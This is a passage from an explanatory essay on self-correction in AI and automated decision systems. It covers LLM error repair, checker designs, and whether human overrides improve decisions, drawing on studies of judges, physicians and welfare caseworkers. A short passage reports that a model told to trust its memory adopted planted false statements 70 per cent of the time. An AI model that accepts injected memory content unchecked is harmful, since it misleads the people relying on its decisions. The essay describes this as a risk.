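The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors in which they misunderstand the problem, whereas weak models make mistakes in arithmetic. The models themselves classified 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's mistakes as calculation errors, compared with 22 per cent of DeepSeek's.

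The idea is plausible, because a system that gets the easy cases right has only hard ones left to fix, but the evidence for it is weak. If DeepSeek had fixed three more errors, it would have matched GPT-3.5, and the models may have misclassified their own mistakes. Li also tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that marked every answer as wrong would have scored 100 per cent.

If detection were the only obstacle, telling a model which of its answers were wrong should let it fix most of them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this on five models using four-option questions. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, accuracy rose by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). On such questions, a model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the other three options would fix a third of its mistakes on average.

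In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their mistakes together with the right answers. They had each model write a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 per cent, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models, which are many times larger.

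Some failures to detect mistakes seem to depend on where the mistake appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the test with the same statement also presented as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false arithmetic when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but flagged it 87 per cent of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 53 to 93 per cent. Repeating the statement within the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the improvement depended on how the statement was labelled, not just on its repetition.

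Relabelling produced a clear increase in 10 of the 12 combinations tested, which covered nine models and three types of problem. Each combination had only about 30 problems, which Chen and colleagues had selected because the model failed to correct itself unprompted. Their explanation is that training teaches models to respond to what other people and tools tell them, but gives them little practice at singling out and rejecting one of their own statements.

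Relabelling hardly changed the final answers, because the models had often reached the right result without mentioning the mistake. In a benefits system, relabelling might therefore improve the error log more than the decisions claimants receive. It also relies on the model treating outside statements with suspicion. When Chen and colleagues told a model to treat the memory as true without checking it, the share of false statements it adopted rose from 3 to 70 per cent.

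### Repeated attempts

If one round of correction leaves 445 errors, a second round with the same *b* and *c* would leave 226, and a third 139. The number would never reach zero, because each round also makes some right decisions wrong. Accuracy approaches a ceiling of *c*/(*b* + *c*), which here is 99.2 per cent, or about 83 errors. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this form, in which the gap between accuracy and the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion in every round.

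The errors that survive the first round of repair are probably the hard ones. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs, found that 53 per cent of the total improvement came at the first attempt. Among the runs that never succeeded, between 38 and 49 per cent produced the same wrong program ten times. Repair mostly worked on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's first tries at that task had passed.

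If the benefits system's second round fixed only 10 per cent of the 445 remaining errors, it would correct about 45 decisions but introduce errors into 48 of the 9,555 correct ones. The agency would pay for the extra computing and get slightly worse results. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, which often failed to recognise their correct answers and, over several rounds, introduced more errors than they fixed.

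Some published curves hide this danger. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that success on image tasks rose from about 62 per cent at the first attempt to 70 at the second and 79 by the fifth. These figures are cumulative, so they cannot fall. An agent in use benefits from its best attempt only if it has some way to identify that attempt.

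A model can also use the extra computing to answer the question several times from scratch and take the most common answer, a method called voting. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, voting over nine answers scored 88.2 per cent, while debate between copies of the model, also using nine answers, scored 83.0 per cent. An apparent gain from criticism may come simply from having more answers to choose from.

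The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. None of the studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026, which may well detect and correct more of their mistakes. If those models also start out more accurate, they have fewer chances to change right answers to wrong ones.

### Outside signals

A database, a test or a second document can supply information that intrinsic self-correction lacks. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise itself succeeded on general tasks. It concluded that correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available, and that large-scale training for correction can also help.

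*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that a language model got 22 per cent of its molecular formulas wrong. The checking system detected 82 per cent of these errors and gave the model the correct reference values, and the model then repaired 97 per cent of the detected errors. Multiplying the two rates gives a *c*, the share of all errors corrected, of about 80 per cent. At that rate, 4.5 per cent of the formulas would still be wrong, close to the 4 per cent observed.

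The repair depended on the reference value. A warning alone would only have made the model try again, with almost no chance of success, because the compound was obscure and the model had never learned it.

In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues tested a self-correction method called Reflexion on six datasets, with and without outside tools. Without tools, it lowered average accuracy on five of the six, including by 19 points on GSM8K. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six. However, CRITIC, another method that used tools, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by nine points.

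An outside signal must be relevant to the decision it is used to check. If a benefits system compares a payslip with the employer's tax return, it can catch a misread income figure, but it can't tell whether it has applied the wrong rule to a figure it read correctly. And if the tax return is three months old, the system may replace a correct decision with a wrong one for someone who has just lost her job.

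### Doer, checker and fallback

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often divide the work so that the software doesn't have to repair its own mistakes. One component, the doer, proposes an action, and another, the checker, tests whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, a fallback takes over and does something simpler and safer. The vehicle monitor that Salako and Muhammad analysed is a checker, and the fallback could be braking to a stop.

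At the benefits agency, the doer might read the claim and draft a decision, the checker might compare the income with tax records, and the fallback might be to send the claim to a caseworker. The checker has to detect errors but doesn't have to locate or fix them. A false alarm takes up a caseworker's time and delays the claim, but it doesn't by itself produce a wrong decision.

False alarms can take up a lot of caseworkers' time. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a language model writes "Wait", a common sign that it is about to revise its reasoning. After training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, the word followed 73.7 per cent of passages with a planted error and 25.4 per cent of passages without one. A checker with those rates would send caseworkers 737 of the agency's 1,000 wrong decisions and miss the other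 263. It would also send them 2,286 right decisions, so about three in four referrals would be needless.

The design also depends on the checker failing in different cases from the doer. The chance that an error gets through is the chance that the doer is wrong multiplied by the chance that the checker misses that kind of error. Suppose the checker misses 10 per cent of the random mistakes that testers plant in claims. The agency might then expect it to miss 100 of 1,000 real errors. But if most of the real errors come from a payslip layout that the checker also misreads, it might miss 700.

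In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

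Language models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. An agency that buys its doer and checker from different companies therefore gets less independence between them than it might expect.

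Using the same model to produce and check an answer is riskier still. The engineering blog post *The Self-Correction Loop That Shared Its Verifier's Blind Spot* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a failure in which the checker was the original model with a different prompt. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a checker might help somewhat, since a model examines a statement more critically when it appears to come from elsewhere, but closer scrutiny can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

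A weaker second model can reduce the first model's accuracy if the first defers to it. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a set of 500 arithmetic problems, each with a worked solution by Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its own wrong answers but broke 114 of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent, only slightly better than using Llama alone. The models were solving the problems again rather than judging a proposal, so this isn't a direct test of a checker, but it does show that the usefulness of a second opinion depends on how well the model receiving it can tell when it is right.

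AI models used as judges can get the direction of a trend wrong. In a small audit for *Inherited, Not Invented*, experts found that a model revised its reasoning more often as training went on, but one of two AI judges found the opposite trend in the same sentences.

### Changing the system itself

To remove the cause of an error, a person or an automated process has to change the system. A patch changes code or a rule, for instance so that the software recognises a new payslip layout. Retraining adjusts a machine-learning model using more examples, which might include caseworkers' overrides. A rollback restores an earlier version.

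A patch can be more precise than retraining because a programmer can usually say which part of the code the patch changes. Retraining adjusts many of the numbers inside a model, so examples meant to improve decisions about weekly wages could also change decisions about pensions.

Faulty fixes are common even among professional programmers. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. Between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were faulty, and 43 per cent of the faulty fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

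More recent figures come from language models, though they measure different things. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 (8 per cent). It broke 100 when it also received material that a second model had written to help it. Since every program worked at the start, the experiment measures only *b*. The extra material might have helped with programs that didn't work.

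A system that keeps earlier versions of its output can undo a bad correction. *CyberCorrect* (2026) reports that when a language model simply tried again, 22.7 per cent of its corrections made the output worse. The rate fell to 8.2 per cent with a system that stored earlier versions, reverted to them when it detected a decline and stopped once progress stalled. The system still had to detect a decline before it could revert, and it did not prevent every one.

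The benefits agency could apply the same accounting to a new version of its software as to a revised decision. It would run the old and new versions on the same claims, establish the correct decisions independently, and count the errors the new version fixed and those it introduced. Comparing only overall accuracy could hide a serious problem, because a version that fixed 300 errors and introduced 50 would look like a clear success even if all 50 were wrongful refusals of people paid weekly.

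Results also depend on the mix of claims. In one of Reitich's experiments, the rates of fixing and breaking, averaged over easy and hard problems, predicted results poorly when the mix changed. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty cut the average prediction error roughly in half. An agency that tested a patch in a month of ordinary wage claims might get quite different results after a factory closure changed the mix. The agency would also need to decide how many cases to test after a change.

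A rollback restores the earlier version's faults as well as its strengths, and it doesn't recall letters that have already gone out. If the faulty version ran for two weeks, the agency has to find and re-examine every claim that version decided, which it can do only if the log recorded which version was running.

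## Whether human overrides make decisions better

When a caseworker overrides a yes-or-no decision, she either fixes an error or creates one, just as software does when it revises its own answer. Her overrides therefore need the same accounting. Write *e* for the system's error rate, *h* for the share of its wrong decisions that she overrides, and *f* for the share of its right decisions that she overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

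*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The left side is the errors she fixes and the right side is the errors she creates, both as shares of all decisions.

Suppose the benefits agency's system doesn't correct itself, and caseworkers review all 10,000 of its monthly decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. They override 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones, so they fix 600 errors and create 450 new ones. That leaves 850 errors, so the 10,000 reviews have cut errors by 15 per cent. If the caseworkers overrode 7 per cent of the right decisions instead, they would create 630 errors and leave 1,030, more than if they had reviewed nothing.

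As with self-correction, this test gets harder to pass as the system gets more accurate, even if some of that accuracy comes from the system correcting its own errors. At 90 per cent accuracy, a caseworker has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times as likely.

A caseworker can catch most of a system's errors and still make its decisions worse overall. One who judges 85 per cent of claims correctly, whether or not the system got them right, and always follows her own judgement would override 850 of the system's 1,000 errors. She would also override 1,350 correct decisions, so the total number of errors would rise to 1,500. A caseworker who is less accurate than the system can still improve its decisions, but only if she is selective about when to override it.

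The inequality holds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, 600 of the 1,050 overrides (57 per cent) were right. The agency could check this without knowing *e*, *h* or *f* by having someone independently establish the right answers for a random sample of overridden claims.

The threshold of one half applies only if all errors are equally bad. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as an overpayment, a caseworker should override a refusal if the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in four. She should override an approval only if the chance that the approval is wrong exceeds three in four.

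### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure *h* and *f*, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong, and the easiest way is to plant the errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

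On the first ten recordings, the physicians were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the AI alone, which made one error. If the physicians never caught that error, they must have overridden about 10 per cent of the AI's right recommendations (*f*), and if they always caught it, about 21 per cent. Even with a perfect catch rate (*h*), they would have been less accurate than the AI alone if *f* was above 11 per cent.

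On the last ten recordings every recommendation was wrong, so every right answer was an override. The physicians were right 58 per cent of the time, so *h* was 58 per cent, close to the figure assumed for the agency. The AI scored zero on these recordings, but physicians without its advice did better than those who had it.

The override formula compares reviewed decisions with those of the system alone. An agency whose caseworkers used to decide claims themselves should also ask whether reviewed decisions are better than the ones caseworkers made on their own. In the last three sets of recordings, the physicians did better than the AI alone but worse than they did unassisted. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that either comparison could define successful oversight, so anyone who claims that oversight works should say which one they mean. Schlicker's team relates its results to a 2024 meta-analysis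 by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The trial also tested a popular remedy, which is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that the advice updates their judgement instead of replacing it. Half the physicians classified each recording by themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. This didn't help overall. On the last ten recordings, this group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the physicians who saw the recommendation first. Because the AI was wrong on all ten, every physician who switched to agree with it gave up a right answer.

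The physicians' unassisted accuracy did not decline during the experiment, but their confidence in it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

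The advantage of seeing the AI first may not hold up in a larger trial, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired the sound of one heart with the picture of another to hint that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. The bad advice always came last, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results. None of this changes the finding that the physicians overrode good advice too often while the system was working well, which doesn't depend on the last ten recordings.

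Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to help them notice that it does. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of warned participants reported detecting errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and participants who accepted more of its biased advice tended to find it more helpful. A caseworker may know that the system gets one claim in ten wrong without knowing whether the claim she is reviewing is one of them.

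In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from a fair one. If people override bad advice as often as good advice (*h* = *f*), their overrides reduce errors only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

### When the right answer is in plain sight

Heart sounds are hard to classify, so a wrong answer may reflect ignorance more than deference. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed most of this difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had either four right answers and deserved 8, which made the proposed mark too harsh, or one right answer and deserved 2, which made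 it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI grader, and each teacher then gave her own mark.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.9 points when teachers thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 when they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

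Wrongly refusing someone benefits is a serious error, so the result should worry the agency. But the label saying who proposed the mark explains only a small part of the error. The proposed mark was off by three points, and teachers with the answer in front of them corrected only about half of that even when they thought a human had proposed it. People seem to anchor on a number they are given, whoever or whatever produced it.

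Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, whether the grading was harsh or lenient. They also asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they describe this evidence as suggestive. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results give an agency little reason to think recruiting technically confident reviewers would solve the problem.

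### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

People may take more care when a real child could come to harm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally produced unusual evidence on this. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored the risk to the children in each call from 1 to 20. Staff used the score, the caller's account and county records to decide whether to investigate. If the tool put a child in the top bands for risk of removal from home, it flagged the call for "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval.

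The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff overrode 34 per cent of the mandatory flags by not investigating the flagged calls. The override rate was 43 per cent for calls that should not have carried the flag.

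Staff were much better at recognising scores that were too low. Of the calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff investigated calls that should have had the mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

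The direction of an error matters in other settings too, though not always in the same way. Greek teachers were more likely to let a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI. Judges in Maryland tended to follow mistakenly low sentencing recommendations for violent offences and discount mistakenly high ones, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite.

The hotline's percentages don't fit the override formula because a "wrong" score in this study is one that the tool failed to calculate as its designers intended. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular family, and the county never expected staff to follow the score every time. A worker who dropped a correctly flagged call may have had a good reason, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The study shows that staff could distinguish faulty scores from sound ones to some extent,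 but not that they did better than the tool would have done alone.

Some evidence suggests that staff did better with the tool than without it. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after they had the tool, but the share of investigations that led to services, or connected the family to a case already open, rose from 37 to 44 per cent. The comparison is incomplete because no investigator visited the families whose calls staff dropped. This problem, known as selective labels, limits most field studies of overrides, including those of courts and employers.

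### Overrides by judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes in bail decisions. In the large American city it studies, an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial (missing a court date or being arrested again). The algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge decides.

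A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm and ends up with less misconduct than this must know something that the risk scores don't capture.

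The outcomes are missing for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. Like the contraction method, the researchers' solution relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct in 10 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 11 per cent. Extending that trend suggests a misconduct rate of 12 per cent if a judge released them all. The researchers repeat the calculation for different cutoffs in the risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

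The method's weak point is that it extends a line beyond what any judge did. The paper tests several ways of drawing that line. One version stops at the most lenient judge and calculates a range for the remaining defendants, and it gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

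*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service work. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to do so made worse hires on average. A few managers may have overruled the test wisely, as a few of the judges did, but the firms' average would not show it.

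Medical research is more mixed, and suggests that people with the same power to disagree can use it very differently. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which found that physicians mostly had no good medical reason to depart from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

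### What good overriders know

An agency can't identify the people who override well by counting their overrides. The best bail judges and the rest overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar politics and years of experience. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

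The best judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts alone. Anything else that influences a judge, such as something she hears in court, makes her depart from the model's prediction. The best judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the extra information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by sticking to their usual reading of the recorded facts.

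A survey of the judges suggests that the useful information concerned mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the best judges said they gave more importance when deciding on money bail. The weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that they also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

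The same distinction would apply at the benefits agency. A caseworker who has phoned a claimant's employer knows something the software doesn't. If she is instead still thinking about last week's fraud case, she has no extra information about this claimant, though she may feel just as sure.

Staff in Allegheny County probably did well largely because they had other sources of information. They could listen to the call and open the county's records, which held the correct values even when the tool had read them as zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, which matters more as the experienced staff retire.

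The tool showed only a score, without an explanation or the values behind it. If it had shown the values, someone might have noticed the zeros and discovered the fault. But staff might also have believed that they had already seen the records and didn't need to open them.

The heart-sound trial gave the physicians much less information. They had the patient's age group and sex, the place on the chest where the recording was made, and the recording itself, which the AI had supposedly already analysed. Beyond their skill in interpreting heart sounds, they had hardly any independent facts to add. Agarwal and others (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their decisions on average unless they also received contextual information.

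The Greek teachers showed that information isn't enough. People also have to learn how much weight to give each clue, which requires finding out how their earlier overrides turned out. There is less evidence on feedback, but a lack of feedback may explain why the best judges were no more experienced than the others. A judge who detains someone harmless never discovers her mistake, so ten more years on the bench may teach her little about such mistakes.

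The agency could give its caseworkers feedback by checking a sample of their overrides against independent decisions and telling them the results. If 57 per cent of a caseworker's overrides are right, the agency needs to check at least 200 of them before it can be reasonably confident that she is doing better than chance. At 40 overrides a month, this would take five months, and the software may have changed by then. Pooling results across caseworkers by type of claim would be quicker and could show, for example, that caseworkers are usually right about irregular wages and usually wrong about pensions.

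A uniform rule about overrides will suit some people badly. Making every judge follow the algorithm would have helped nine in ten but wasted the skill of the rest. Angelova and colleagues propose learning from the most skilled people and, where teaching fails, constraining the least skilled. For instance, they suggest that judges might do better if they learned to consider a defendant's finances when setting money bail. They haven't tested this, and the best judges' skill may lie in something harder to teach than a list of factors.

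### The cost of disagreeing

A caseworker who thinks a decision is wrong still has to decide whether to say so. Disagreeing may take longer than agreeing, and if she is mistaken, people may blame her instead of the system.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, apart from any information it gives about the defendant. If a released defendant reoffends, the judge can cite a lenient recommendation in her defence, but a recommendation against release makes her easier to blame.

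Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges standing in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their usual behaviour afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so public scrutiny apparently made the judges follow these recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate.

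Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have received such a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The rise may be due partly to better information and partly to the trouble of asking a supervisor, but the study can't separate the two. The approval requirement was evidently not prohibitive, since staff still overrode a third of the flags.

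*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar arrangement for welfare claims in a Dutch municipality. Caseworkers there use Avola, a program that applies the written eligibility rules and recommends a decision. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say. One participant, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, pointed out that the register can't show the conditions under which caseworkers make that final decision. They may be short of time, and if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they may have to justify doing so in a report that quality-assurance staff then check.

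Sterz and colleagues feared that this kind of paperwork would discourage sound overrides. It is unknown whether it does so here. De Troya and colleagues had eight participants, none of them a caseworker, and did not measure how often anyone overrode Avola. The remark about pressure was also qualified with "perhaps".

Such a report could in fact improve decisions or make them worse, depending on which overrides it deters. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes for the benefits agency:

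| Arrangement | *h* | *f* | Fixed | Created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 60% | 5% | 600 | 450 | 850 |
| Report deters mostly mistaken overrides | 40% | 1% | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| Report deters mostly sound overrides | 20% | 4% | 200 | 360 | 1,160 |

In the second row, the caseworkers catch fewer errors than before, but the agency ends up with fewer errors overall because the caseworkers overturn fewer correct decisions. In the third row, the agency would be better off with no overrides.

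A caseworker who has to write a report for each override will probably keep the ones she feels surest of and the ones easiest to justify on paper. If these are also the ones most likely to be right, the requirement screens out weaker overrides. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that confidence is a good guide, since the physicians lost confidence in their judgement while it was as good as ever. Ease of justification is also unreliable. A caseworker can attach a payslip that the software misread, but she may struggle to document why a claimant's account on the phone was convincing, and the bail study suggests that some of the most valuable information is hard to document in this way.

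The bias towards agreement comes from the difference in effort, so the agency could remove it by requiring the same effort either way. Caseworkers might write one line giving the main reason for each decision, whether they accept or reject the recommendation, and quality-assurance staff might check equal numbers of each. These checks would also give the agency a record of wrong recommendations that caseworkers approved, which it lacks when staff review only overrides. This remedy is inferred from the research on incentives, and these studies did not test it. Caseworkers can also come to write the line as automatically as they would click a button.

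The agency would still need to measure the results. The Dutch municipality's own assessment of Avola includes a question about which error metrics it used. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If so, *e* is very small, and caseworkers would have to be extremely selective for their overrides to do more good than harm. But the municipality has no figures that would show if this answer were wrong.

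## How self-correction changes trust and vigilance

Self-correction makes a system more accurate before reviewers see its decisions, so they have to be more selective about which ones they override. At the rates assumed earlier, it cuts the benefits agency's errors from 1,000 to 445 in 10,000 decisions. Suppose the same caseworkers then review all 10,000 and still override 60 per cent of wrong decisions (*h*) and 5 per cent of right ones (*f*). They fix 267 errors and create about 478, which leaves about 656 errors, more than if they had not reviewed the decisions at all.

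The caseworkers are no less skilled than before, but they now have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake, so the share of their overrides that are right falls from 57 to 36 per cent. To avoid adding more errors than they fix, they would have to keep *f* below about 2.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent before self-correction. If the remaining errors were also harder to spot and *h* fell to 30 per cent, the limit would halve to 1.4 per cent.

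| Arrangement | Errors before review | *h* | *f* | Fixed | Created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 1,000 | 60% | 5% | 600 | 450 | 850 |
| Self-correction only | 445 | – | – | – | – | 445 |
| Both, same caseworkers | 445 | 60% | 5% | 267 | 478 | 656 |
| Both, errors harder to spot | 445 | 30% | 5% | 134 | 478 | 789 |
| Both, caseworkers also more hesitant | 445 | 30% | 1% | 134 | 96 | 407 |

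A manager could easily misread these results. If the agency began with review and added self-correction later, errors would fall from 850 to 656, and she might conclude that the two safeguards work well together. She would have to try self-correction without review to find out that review was now creating more errors than it fixed. Even then, she might want to keep review if the 267 errors it fixed were mostly wrongful refusals and the 478 it created were mostly small overpayments.

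In the last row, caseworkers catch only 30 per cent of the errors but still do some good, because they rarely overturn a correct decision. So the effect of self-correction on review depends on how it changes both *f* and *h*.

### Why the remaining errors may be harder to find

The share of errors that caseworkers catch, *h*, can fall even if they stay just as alert. Suppose that 600 of the original 1,000 errors are easy and caseworkers catch 80 per cent of them, while the other 400 are hard and they catch 30 per cent. Overall, they catch 60 per cent. If the software learns to fix all the easy errors, the same caseworkers will catch 30 per cent of the remaining errors.

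This assumes that the same errors are easy for people and software to catch. If the software is good at rechecking sums but never detects that a payslip belongs to the claimant's brother, self-correction might leave errors that a caseworker would spot at once, and *h* could rise. The agency could test this by having someone independently decide a sample of claims that had been through self-correction, then comparing the results with the caseworkers' reviews.

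### Rare errors

People also tend to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched displays for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022).

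Self-correction reduces the agency's wrong decisions from one in ten to about one in 22, a much smaller change than the drop from half to one in a hundred. Even if errors became as rare as one in a hundred, a proportional drop would lower *h* only from 60 to about 50 per cent. The comparison is loose because finding an object on a screen is different from judging a claim, but it suggests that rarity alone would not halve the catch rate.

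The effect seems to extend to experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in ways besides how common cancer was, although Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

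The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, flagging 20 per cent of healthy mammograms compared with 27 per cent in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. The usual explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. If the figures held for 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the change from laboratory to clinic would mean 18 more missed cancers and 693 fewer needless recalls. The total number of errors would fall, but few people would give a missed cancer and a needless recall equal weight. An agency might well accept a similar trade-off on small overpayments. Rarity may therefore lower both *h* and *f*, as in the last row of the table, without necessarily making review worse.

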